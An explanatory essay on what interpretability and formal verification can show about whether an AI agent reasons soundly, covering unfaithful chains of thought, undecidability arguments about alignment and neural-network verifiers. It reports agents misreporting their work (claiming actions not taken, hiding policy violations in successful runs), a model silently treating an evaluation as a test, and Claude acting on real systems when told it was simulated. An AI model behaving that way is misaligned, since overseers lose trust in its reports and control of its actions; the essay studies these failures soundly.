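# Verifying that an AI agent reasons soundly: what interpretability and formal verification can and cannot establish

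## What it means for an agent to reason correctly

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until a task ends. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers and process payments. People who rely on an agent want to know that it reasons soundly, meaning that its steps follow from one another and its premises fit the evidence it had. Two research fields are relevant to that question. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer, to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the proof covers. Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent and compute. Developers also test how agents behave and read the reasoning that agents write down. These kinds of evidence support different claims, and people can easily mistake evidence that an agent behaved well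 for evidence that it reasoned well.

### How a language-model agent works

The agent is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During initial training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and finished tasks. Programmers don't write the rules for how the finished network handles a particular task, such as processing an invoice.

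When the network processes a text, it turns the words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute a probability for each possible next fragment. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a research post by the developer of the Claude models, describes activations as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. Software then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can produce different answers.

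Many models write out some reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, can affect what the model does next because everything the model writes becomes part of its next input. For example, the model can use a subtotal it wrote down earlier. To act, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a database query or a payment order. Ordinary software carries out the request and appends the result to the text, which the model then uses to write its next step. The agent's only information about the company and its suppliers comes from this growing text, so a misreading near the start can affect everything after it.

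### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company has an agent that pays supplier invoices under two rules. It may not pay more than $10,000 without a manager's approval, and it may pay only into accounts on the company's list. This job is realistic. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, includes a task in which the agent must match six supplier invoices line by line against purchase orders and delivery receipts and post only those that match in full. Another task includes an expense report that the agent must leave alone because the company has already reimbursed it.

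The agent pays invoice 1041, for $8,200, to a packaging supplier. Two weeks later the supplier emails a document numbered 1041-R and explains that it is a corrected copy, with a new tax number, and replaces the original. The agent searches the ledger for 1041-R, finds no payment, writes that the invoice is new, and sends another $8,200 to the supplier's usual account. The agent has obeyed both rules, since the amount is under the limit and the account is on the list, but it has paid the same bill twice.

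*TRACE* (2026) contains a similar worked case. An agent handles a $45,000 invoice under a written procedure that requires no procurement review below $50,000. The company has since lowered the threshold to $25,000, but nobody updated the procedure. The agent's database query returns a flag marking the vendor for procurement review. The procedure does not mention that field, and the agent moves on after noting that the vendor is approved and low-risk. The next query shows that procurement approval is still pending, but the agent counts that check as passed too, because the amounts match.

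### Four properties that can come apart

People who call a decision "correct" may mean that it turned out well, which depends partly on luck. If the invoice agent pays without looking for a delivery receipt and the goods happen to have arrived, the outcome is good but the decision was careless. A decision that was reasonable on the available evidence can also lose the company money, for example if the agent checks the receipt, finds it in order and pays, but the warehouse clerk signed for a delivery that never came.

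An argument is valid, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The reasoning behind the duplicate payment was valid: any invoice missing from the ledger is a new debt; 1041-R is missing from the ledger; therefore 1041-R is a new debt. The fault was in the first premise, which the supplier's email contradicted. Logicians call an argument "sound" only if it is valid and its premises are true. That standard is too strict for an agent, because the clerk's false signature would make its reasoning unsound through no fault of its own. The agent's premises therefore need only fit the evidence it had.

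Invalid steps can also lead to a right answer. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for 15 percent of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 and reports 12. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16, but the two mistakes cancel and 12 is correct.

Finally, the reasons an agent gives may not be the ones that led it to act. Suppose an agent writes that it paid an invoice because the invoice matched the order and the receipt. The invoice did match both, but the email's subject line read "final notice", and when an engineer deletes those two words and reruns the case, the agent holds the invoice for a query. The explanation gave good reasons for paying but didn't fully account for why the agent paid. An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that actually produced the answer or action. *Counterfactual Simulation Training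 for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) says that a chain of thought commonly falls short by including something that played no part in the real reasoning or by omitting something that mattered causally. The invoice explanation is an example of the second failure because it omits the effect of the subject line.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate unfaithful reasoning with a right triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 centimeters and whose perimeter is therefore 30. If the question includes a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, a model may change the last line of its reasoning and its answer to 32 without mentioning the hint. They expect a chain of thought to identify the causally important factors and describe correctly how these relate, but not to list every internal computation. They also include logical soundness among their criteria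 for a faithful explanation, but don't strictly require it, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. This seems right, because an agent that wrote "I pay anything marked urgent", and did so, would be describing its reasoning faithfully even though that reasoning put the company at risk.

Two papers measure how often agents violate procedure while achieving good results, which is not the same as how often they reason badly. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined three models on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes concealed a violation, such as a misstated policy or a claim to have done something the agent had not done. The count is broad, since it includes leaving a customer's question unanswered, and GPT-5, one of the three models, also did much of the judging. *Willful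 Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score, all by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A frequent violation there was a breach of form, in which the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message.

Advani's comes closer. Among correct answers from three small models, 50 to 69 percent came with flawed steps. Other models graded each step from 0 to 1, and an answer counted as flawed if its average fell below 0.8, so one wrong step in four was enough. The three models tested are also far weaker than today's leading ones. A more serious problem is that the grades apply to the written steps. Barez and colleagues describe models that write down a wrong intermediate value, such as 16 for the triangle's third side, but continue with the right one. A flawed step in a correct answer may therefore reflect either flawed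 reasoning or an inaccurate account of adequate reasoning.

### Three things to examine

An investigator can examine what the agent did, what it wrote on the way, or what the network computed.

Actions are the easiest to check because they leave records, but the final state of the ledger is only part of the record. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that in a run of thousands of actions, an agent can take a shortcut that happens to work, or do harm that a correct final result would hide. A reviewer with a full log can answer most questions about which rules the agent kept.

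A reviewer can find some mistakes in the chain of thought that the ledger doesn't show. Someone who reads "1041-R is a new invoice" next to the supplier's email will find the mistake in a minute. But the same reviewer would find nothing wrong in the "final notice" case, where every written sentence is true.

Interpretability studies the model's activations and weights, which can hold information that the model never writes down. In one Anthropic test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, a tool that translates activations into text produced signs, 16 percent of the time, that Claude was treating the situation as a test. Claude's written text never mentioned this. Anthropic also warns that the translations are sometimes wrong and can invent details. The internal computation produces the payment, so in principle it is the best place to look for the real reasons, but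 researchers may not yet be able to read it well enough for practical use. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, calls it unclear how much unique, practical value such techniques offer.

### What a specification covers

Formal verification needs a specification, a precise statement of what an output, action or network must satisfy. Let f be the agent, treated as a function from inputs to outputs, let X be the set of inputs under consideration, and let φ (phi) be the condition. A constraint on outputs then has the form:

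**for every input x in X, the pair (x, f(x)) satisfies φ.**

For the invoice agent, x contains the invoice, the email, the ledger, the account list and any approvals on file, and f(x) is the payment order. The condition φ requires that x contain an approval if the amount in f(x) exceeds $10,000, and that the account in f(x) appear on the list in x. A counterexample, which would refute the specification, is an input in X for which the payment violates φ. The second payment to the packaging supplier is a duplicate, but it meets both requirements, so it is not a counterexample.

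The formula doesn't refer to how the agent reached f(x). If two agents issue the same order for every x in X, then for any φ, either both satisfy it or neither does, even if one reads the email and the ledger while the other looks the case up in an enormous table. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explicitly states that properties of this kind concern input and output, not how the network comes up with the answer.

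A third rule, against paying the same debt twice, would help, provided someone can define "the same debt". A rule that compared invoice numbers would have let 1041-R through. Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that the specification captures what people need. The duplicate payment is a failure of validation, because it met a specification that left out something people need.

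A more ambitious repair counts the chain of thought as part of f(x) and requires each written step to follow from the ones before. Text that meets this requirement can still be unfaithful to the model's actual computation. Another option is to write conditions on the activations themselves, but this requires knowing which activation values amount to having understood the supplier's email. Interpretability researchers would have to work that out before anyone could prove that the conditions hold.

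Agents complicate the formula because they act many times. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's plan as a sequence of actions, π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), and defines verification as deciding whether π satisfies φ. The condition φ can then concern the order of actions, for example that authentication must come before access to data. Checking one finished plan is much easier than proving that every plan the agent might produce will satisfy φ, because the model chooses its words partly at random and the proof has to cover every possible output.

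### Proof, statistics and two meanings of "sound"

A proof covers every input in X, even when X is infinite, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and statistics extends the result to similar ones. If an agent fails with probability p on each invoice, independently, the chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So after 1,000 correct test payments, the company can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above roughly 0.3 percent. At 100,000 invoices a year, that could still mean up to about 300 bad payments, and it assumes that next year's invoices resemble the test set. Proof would be better, but according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's statement, current formal techniques cannot give strong assurance about the behavior of the most advanced systems.

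In this literature, "sound" also describes the program that does the checking. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, though it may fail to certify a true one. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a verifier can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and soundness requires only that the property be true whenever the verifier returns "holds", so a verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires counterexamples to be genuine. Both definitions apply to the method as described, and bugs in the implementation can break the guarantee. *SoundnessBench* (2024) was created because of such bugs, which are revealed when a counterexample is found to a property that a verifier has certified.

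The two meanings are independent. A sound verifier could certify that the invoice agent obeys both payment rules while the agent still misreads its email.

### When the process matters

For some work, a bad process is harmless if its outputs are good. When a computer checks every line of a mathematical proof, how the author found the proof doesn't matter. A company that reconciles all its agent's payments the next morning, and can reverse them, may reasonably judge the agent by results.

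That position is weaker in new situations, because past successes are a guide to the next case only if whatever produced them still works there. An agent that treats every unfamiliar invoice number as a new debt will record debts correctly until a supplier first sends a corrected invoice under a new number. The setting can also change in larger ways. For example, Anthropic has reported incidents in which Claude, told that it was in a simulation without internet access, acted on real systems.

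Other decisions have outcomes that never show whether they were right. Suppose the agent advises the company to settle a disputed invoice rather than go to court. If the company settles, nobody learns what a judge would have awarded. A reviewer can still ask whether the agent read the contract correctly and whether its advice followed from that reading.

Rare, severe errors are hard to rule out by testing because it takes so many trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent would empty a company's main account into a fraudster's in no more than one payment in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 trials without that error. A new version of the model may mean starting the count again. Evidence about how the agent decides could reveal the weakness sooner, if that evidence is reliable.

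## What mathematics says about the limits of checking

Several theorems limit what anyone can learn by checking a program or a neural network. Each covers a particular kind of question about a particular class of systems, and a real agent may or may not belong to that class. The theorems therefore don't show that verifying an AI system is impossible, though people sometimes cite them as proof that it is.

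### Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, which of the two will happen. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Any such property is undecidable, which means that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

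*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2021) illustrates the reasoning with a few lines of code, which can be adapted to payments. Given any program P that makes no payments, we can write a new program that runs P and then pays a fraudster. The new program pays the fraudster if and only if P finishes. A procedure that could determine, for every program, whether it ever pays the fraudster could therefore determine whether P finishes, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every P. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes another program, which runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

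The theorem rules out a procedure that always answers and is always right. It still allows a sound verifier that may return "unknown", and it allows proofs about particular programs. For example, if P just prints one line and stops, anyone can see that the new program will pay the fraudster. CSER compares this with mathematics in general, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write a program to be easier to check.

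A few individual programs do have true properties that a given formal system cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose a program searches such a system for a contradiction and pays the fraudster if it finds one. The program will never pay, but the system cannot prove that. Programs like this rarely come up by accident. According to CSER, writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

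### Why a network is different from an agent

Rice's theorem does not apply to a neural network with a fixed input length. Such a network performs a fixed number of operations and accepts a finite number of different inputs, so a computer could in principle run it on every one of them. In practice there are far too many. If a language model accepts 1,000 fragments of text, called tokens, and each can be any of 100,000, the number of possible inputs is 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000. A machine that had tried a billion billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36. A useful proof therefore has to cover many inputs at once, just as one can prove that no real number has a negative square without trying each number.

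The network is only one part of an agent. Melo and colleagues point out that developers limit how many steps a language model can take to write its answer, but the agent's outer loop may have no such limit. If the agent can also save files, read them later and run code, the length of the network's input no longer limits how much the agent can remember. An idealized agent with unlimited storage and time could carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

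Real computers have finite memory, so a real agent has a finite number of possible states. But one megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states, which is too many to check one by one. Melo and colleagues therefore want developers to guarantee that an agent stops, for example with a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps.

The counter matters more than the paper's title suggests, because a guarantee that the agent eventually stops is not enough to make its behavior decidable. A program could read an invoice number n, run some other program for n steps, and pay the invoice twice if the other program has finished by then. It would stop on every invoice, but finding out whether it ever pays twice would require knowing whether the other program ever finishes, which is the halting problem again. A fixed cap makes the question decidable, because an agent that takes at most 200 steps,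 and reads a limited amount at each, can meet only finitely many situations, though still far too many to try.

### Claims that alignment is undecidable

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it does what people intend. Several papers use the theorems above to argue that nobody can guarantee this. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment of an AI far more intelligent than any human is impossible in principle. It assumes that such an AI might run arbitrary programs as part of its own operation. CSER replied that engineers could build it not to. Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, also disagreed in 2024, finding that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

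CSER's logic is right, but the assumption is more realistic than it may have seemed in 2021, since companies now use agents that write and run code. Unlike an invoice agent, a coding agent needs to do this, and its developers would have to limit how long each program runs for the theorem not to apply. Even then, as CSER acknowledges, the agent could be too complicated to predict in practice.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls misalignment inevitable in sufficiently general systems, citing a proof based on the halting problem. Undecidability alone would not show this, because even if no procedure can sort every program into aligned and misaligned, some programs may still be aligned, and people may be able to prove it for many of them. The paper's experiments don't test whether misalignment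 is inevitable. They consist of ten debates on ethical topics, in which open models changed their opinions under provocation more readily than proprietary ones.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most detailed argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, which is partly a reply to Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can, in principle, settle whether any one fixed, finite system is safe. But an AI that modifies itself could become any of infinitely many finite systems. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true of all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no procedure can certify safety across all the forms the AI might take.

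Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out only a procedure that works in every case. People can still prove particular statements about all finite structures, for example that every finite list of different numbers has a largest member. The theorem leaves open whether a given safety property would be equally easy to prove.

A second argument deals directly with self-modification. Let P be the set of safe systems, and let Φ (phi, here a capital) be the rule that turns a system x into its next version, Φ(x). Gumbau Mezquita considers this set:

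**{x : x is in P if and only if Φ(x) is in P}**

For a broad class of rules Φ that modify systems and sometimes make a safe one unsafe, no algorithm can determine for every system whether its safety status will stay the same after the change. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. Gumbau Mezquita infers that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing.

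That inference goes too far, because the lack of a procedure for every x doesn't prevent a proof about one x. Suppose the invoice agent rewrites its notes on suppliers every night, while separate software, which the agent cannot alter, blocks any payment above $10,000 that lacks approval. The agent's behavior keeps changing, but a proof that the software enforces the limit remains valid after every rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita later allows for a similar case, in which the theorem no longer applies because the system may make only certain changes. This restriction takes away some of the system's ability to improve itself.

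Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first. A supervisor able to audit a fully general system would have to be equally general, and somebody would then have to verify the supervisor. This is a serious difficulty if the supervisor has to work everything out itself, but less so if the agent must supply a proof with each action, because a simple program can check a proof that was very hard to find. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement too, and notes that it prevents the agent from taking a safe action if the proof would be too complex.

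### Different computations with the same outputs

Rice's theorem is about a program's outputs, not the steps that produce them. Questions about steps can also be undecidable, such as whether a program ever reaches a certain line of its code. A separate difficulty is that even a very small program's steps can't be determined from its outputs, as with the invoice agent that looks its cases up in a table.

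Suppose two programs find the largest number in the list 4, 9, 2, 7. One reads from left to right and stores the largest number so far, which is 4, then 9 for the rest of the list. The other runs a knockout tournament, in which 9 beats 4, 7 beats 2, and 9 beats 7 in the final. Both programs return the right answer for every list, so nobody can tell from the outputs which one is running. Someone who can see the intermediate values can tell, because only the tournament program produces 7 as an intermediate value. Even when two systems' outputs do differ, testers may not be able to find the difference, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a network can contain behavior that no efficient test of its outputs will reveal.

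Looking inside a network may therefore reveal things that testing cannot. But a network has no labeled variable such as "largest so far", so researchers have to infer what its activations stand for. Some first look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces a behavior on its own, and then interpret its components. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that match its intermediate values. To test a match, they change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and see whether both then give the same output.

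Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated whether these methods lead to a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two combinations that give 1.

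The network was small enough for the researchers to examine every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced its behavior perfectly, and any given circuit had several valid interpretations. Both candidate algorithms they tested also matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

"Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases where incompatible explanations could make different predictions. A task with more possible inputs would rule out some of these explanations, but a larger network would also have more places where an explanation could match. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that findings from toy models may not apply to large networks. But the problem does arise in language models. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), researchers can arrive at different circuits for the same behavior depending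 on how they do the analysis.

Nobody can list all the circuits in a large model and count how many work. The "exclusive or" network has 18 connections, which gives 2^18, or 262,144, possible sets of connections. With 100 connections there would be about 10^30. Méloux and colleagues, citing earlier research, call full enumeration computationally intractable for complex models. Existing methods instead estimate the importance of components one at a time, which can miss components that matter only in combination. A researcher who finds one circuit that works usually doesn't know how many others also work.

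Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is well-defined, so researchers can still reject bad explanations even if several good ones remain. Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation only needs to help people predict or control the network.

For many practical purposes that would be enough. Suppose two explanations of the invoice agent fit equally well and differ on which activations represent the supplier's email. If both imply that the agent compares the email with the ledger before it pays, the company has learned what it wanted to know. If only one includes that comparison, the company can't claim to know how the agent decides until it runs an experiment that distinguishes them.

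### Why proofs about networks can take so long

A proof can be very hard to find even when it concerns only the outputs of a finite network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs max(0, x), which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The paper considers whether any input within given limits produces an output within other given limits. To verify a safety property, one chooses output limits that describe a violation and tries to show that no permitted input produces an output within them.

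This problem belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the evidence is an input, and checking it takes one run of the network. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Katz and colleagues proved that it is also NP-complete, meaning that one can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method that always worked for ReLU networks would therefore solve all of those problems quickly too, and computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists.

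The proof turns a well-known NP-complete problem, called 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them together. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the three parts of a condition. One ReLU is enough to compute whether the condition holds:

**y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))**

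The value y is 1 if at least one of the three parts is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the y values for all n conditions, so its output can reach n only if some choice satisfies every condition. A method that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach n could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Katz and colleagues add further ReLUs to handle inputs between 0 and 1.

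Verification is difficult because each ReLU can be either on or off. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations, and in the worst case a verifier may have to check an enormous number of them. But NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and many real ones are easier. For example, if x is always between 6 and 8, then max(0, x − 5) is x − 5, and the verifier doesn't need to check the off position. Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore many of the ReLUs, and they proved several properties of 300-ReLU networks designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) also reports that the method often doesn't need to split a ReLU into its two cases.

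*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies this result to language models. Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly cover today's models, which have fixed input lengths and finite numerical precision, and relies instead on the hardness of verifying ReLU networks. The paper concludes that no checker can be sound, complete and fast at once, where "complete" means that it certifies every aligned system. A company could still get two of the three, for instance with a fast, sound verifier that sometimes reaches no verdict.

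Agarwal also argues that a checker can learn little from a limited number of trials. For example, a system might receive a number between 0 and 1, output 1 if the number exceeds a threshold, and count as aligned if that threshold is at most 0.05. A tester who never tries a number between 0.04 and 0.06 cannot distinguish a system with a threshold of 0.04, which is aligned, from one with a threshold of 0.06, which is not. This limit applies to anyone who sees only outputs, but a checker that reads the program can look up the threshold, and formal verifiers do read a network's weights.

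Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs. The goal was to verify that the output is at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs. A fast, sound method that calculates upper and lower bounds layer by layer certified this property for areas of up to 49 percent of the square. At 64 percent, the result was inconclusive.

The method failed because its bounds were too loose, though Agarwal presents the result as confirmation that the three goals conflict. A complete check of this network would be easy. Its 32 ReLUs have more than 4 billion conceivable on-off combinations, but few of these can occur. Each ReLU switches along a straight line in the two-dimensional space of inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece the network is a linear function, which a computer can check almost instantly. Language models have far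 more inputs and many layers, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

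## Proofs about a trained network

After training, a network's weights are fixed numbers, so anyone who has them can try to prove what the network will do on a range of inputs. Programs called verifiers do this without running the network on each input. They calculate limits that the outputs can't exceed, and when those limits are too loose, they divide the problem into smaller cases. This has worked well for small networks with simple inputs. Researchers are now trying to extend it to the kind of network inside a language model.

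### Bounds and cases

Consider a tiny network whose inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1:

**h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂**

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each value in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2.

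That is true but too weak, since y is the distance between the two inputs and can't be more than 1. The calculation adds the largest h₁, which requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, to the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, even though no input produces both.

Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. But a network with n such units can have 2^n combinations of cases. Since the problem is NP-complete, there is probably no fast method that works for every network.

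Verifiers can often avoid a split by using straight lines instead of intervals. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Therefore:

**h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2**

When we add these, the inputs cancel and leave y ≤ 1, so we don't need to split into cases. The lines work better than intervals here because they keep the dependence on x₁ and x₂. A verifier also needs lines below the ReLU. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works, and the verifier can adjust α to tighten the final result. The strongest verifiers calculate linear bounds first and split into cases only if the bounds don't settle the question, a strategy called branch and bound.

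### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to verify a prototype made up of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

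Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score. Another was that if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. As *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains, everything in such a network except the ReLUs amounts to linear formulas, which standard algorithms handle easily. Reluplex puts off splitting each ReLU into its two cases for as long as possible, which let it verify networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

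The proofs took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The successful proofs covered every encounter within the stated ranges, including ones that no test pilot or simulator had tried. They were useful because the five inputs have physical meanings, which lets an engineer write "directly ahead and approaching" as ranges of numbers. Nobody can do the same for the invoice agent in the first section, because the set of all emails saying that one invoice replaces another has no such description.

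### The 2026 competition

Since 2020 researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part, with 16 sets of problems in the main track and nine in an extra one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report eleven teams, with 24 sets in the main track and six in the extra one. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Four of the sets give an idea of the range:

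| Networks | Weights | Property | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | Limits on the advisory over a range of encounters | 116 seconds |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The same class for every point in a region around some paraphrases | 20 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same label when every pixel value may change by 1/255 | 100 seconds |
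| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same label when between one and 150,528 pixels may change | About 20 minutes on average |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

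VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves the verifiers few possibilities to cover. The vision transformers use an architecture closer to that of language models, but their designers had to simplify them by reducing the number of layers to two or three and replacing one standard operation with another that is easier to verify. The resulting networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

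Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One classifier in the competition labels 84 percent of small test images correctly. For 66 percent, the label is correct and α,β-CROWN can prove that it stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 2/255. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, labels 58 percent correctly, and the verifier can certify 35 percent. Across six networks of this kind, about 5 percent of 60,000 problems remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

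The sentence classifiers are the networks in the competition closest to a chatbot. One is meant to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns the sentence into a list of numbers, which is reduced to 30 numbers before the small classifier processes it. Researchers generate several paraphrases of a sentence, treat each resulting list as a point, draw a box around the points, and use a verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, which could map another paraphrase to a point outside the box.

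The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The competition awards ten points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. To catch errors, it includes a set of networks built from 3-SAT formulas with known answers, using a translation much like the one in Katz and colleagues' hardness proof.

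A subtler difficulty is that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. An output very close to a limit may therefore satisfy a property in the proof but violate it on a real machine, or the reverse. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring each tool to produce a proof when it reports that a property holds. A simpler program could then check the proof, so users wouldn't have to trust the tool.

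### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. For each token, attention calculates how heavily to count the information at other tokens. It does this partly by multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, whereas the ACAS Xu networks multiply their inputs only by fixed weights.

To see why this is harder to bound, take two numbers q and k that can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Their product qk is never more than q, and it is also never more than k. If q is 0.9 and k is 0.1, the product is 0.09, so k is a tight upper bound and q is a very loose one. For other values the opposite is true. An established method always uses the same one of these two bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, instead use a mixture:

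**qk ≤ (1 − α)q + αk**

This holds for any α between 0 and 1, and an optimizer searches for the values of α, one for each bound, that make the whole proof succeed. Liu and colleagues tested this on ten transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. Each proof allowed the numbers representing a single word to vary. The largest transformers had six layers, and at that depth the new method could certify a variation up to 3.6 times as large as the old method could. Even so, they describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

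A larger experiment used GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model with 124 million weights. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when each number representing the input may shift by up to 0.002. They certified that none of the other 19 leading candidates could overtake it in 45 of 50 cases, and that no other token in the vocabulary of about 50,000 could do so in 20 of 50. Each case took about 18 seconds.

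These results are weaker than a complete proof because Zhang and colleagues estimated part of the error by sampling, then doubled that estimate for safety. The region they covered is also extremely small, reaching only 3 to 7 percent of the way to the nearest different token by their calibration. It therefore contains no text except the original, and the result doesn't show what GPT-2 would do if someone changed a word.

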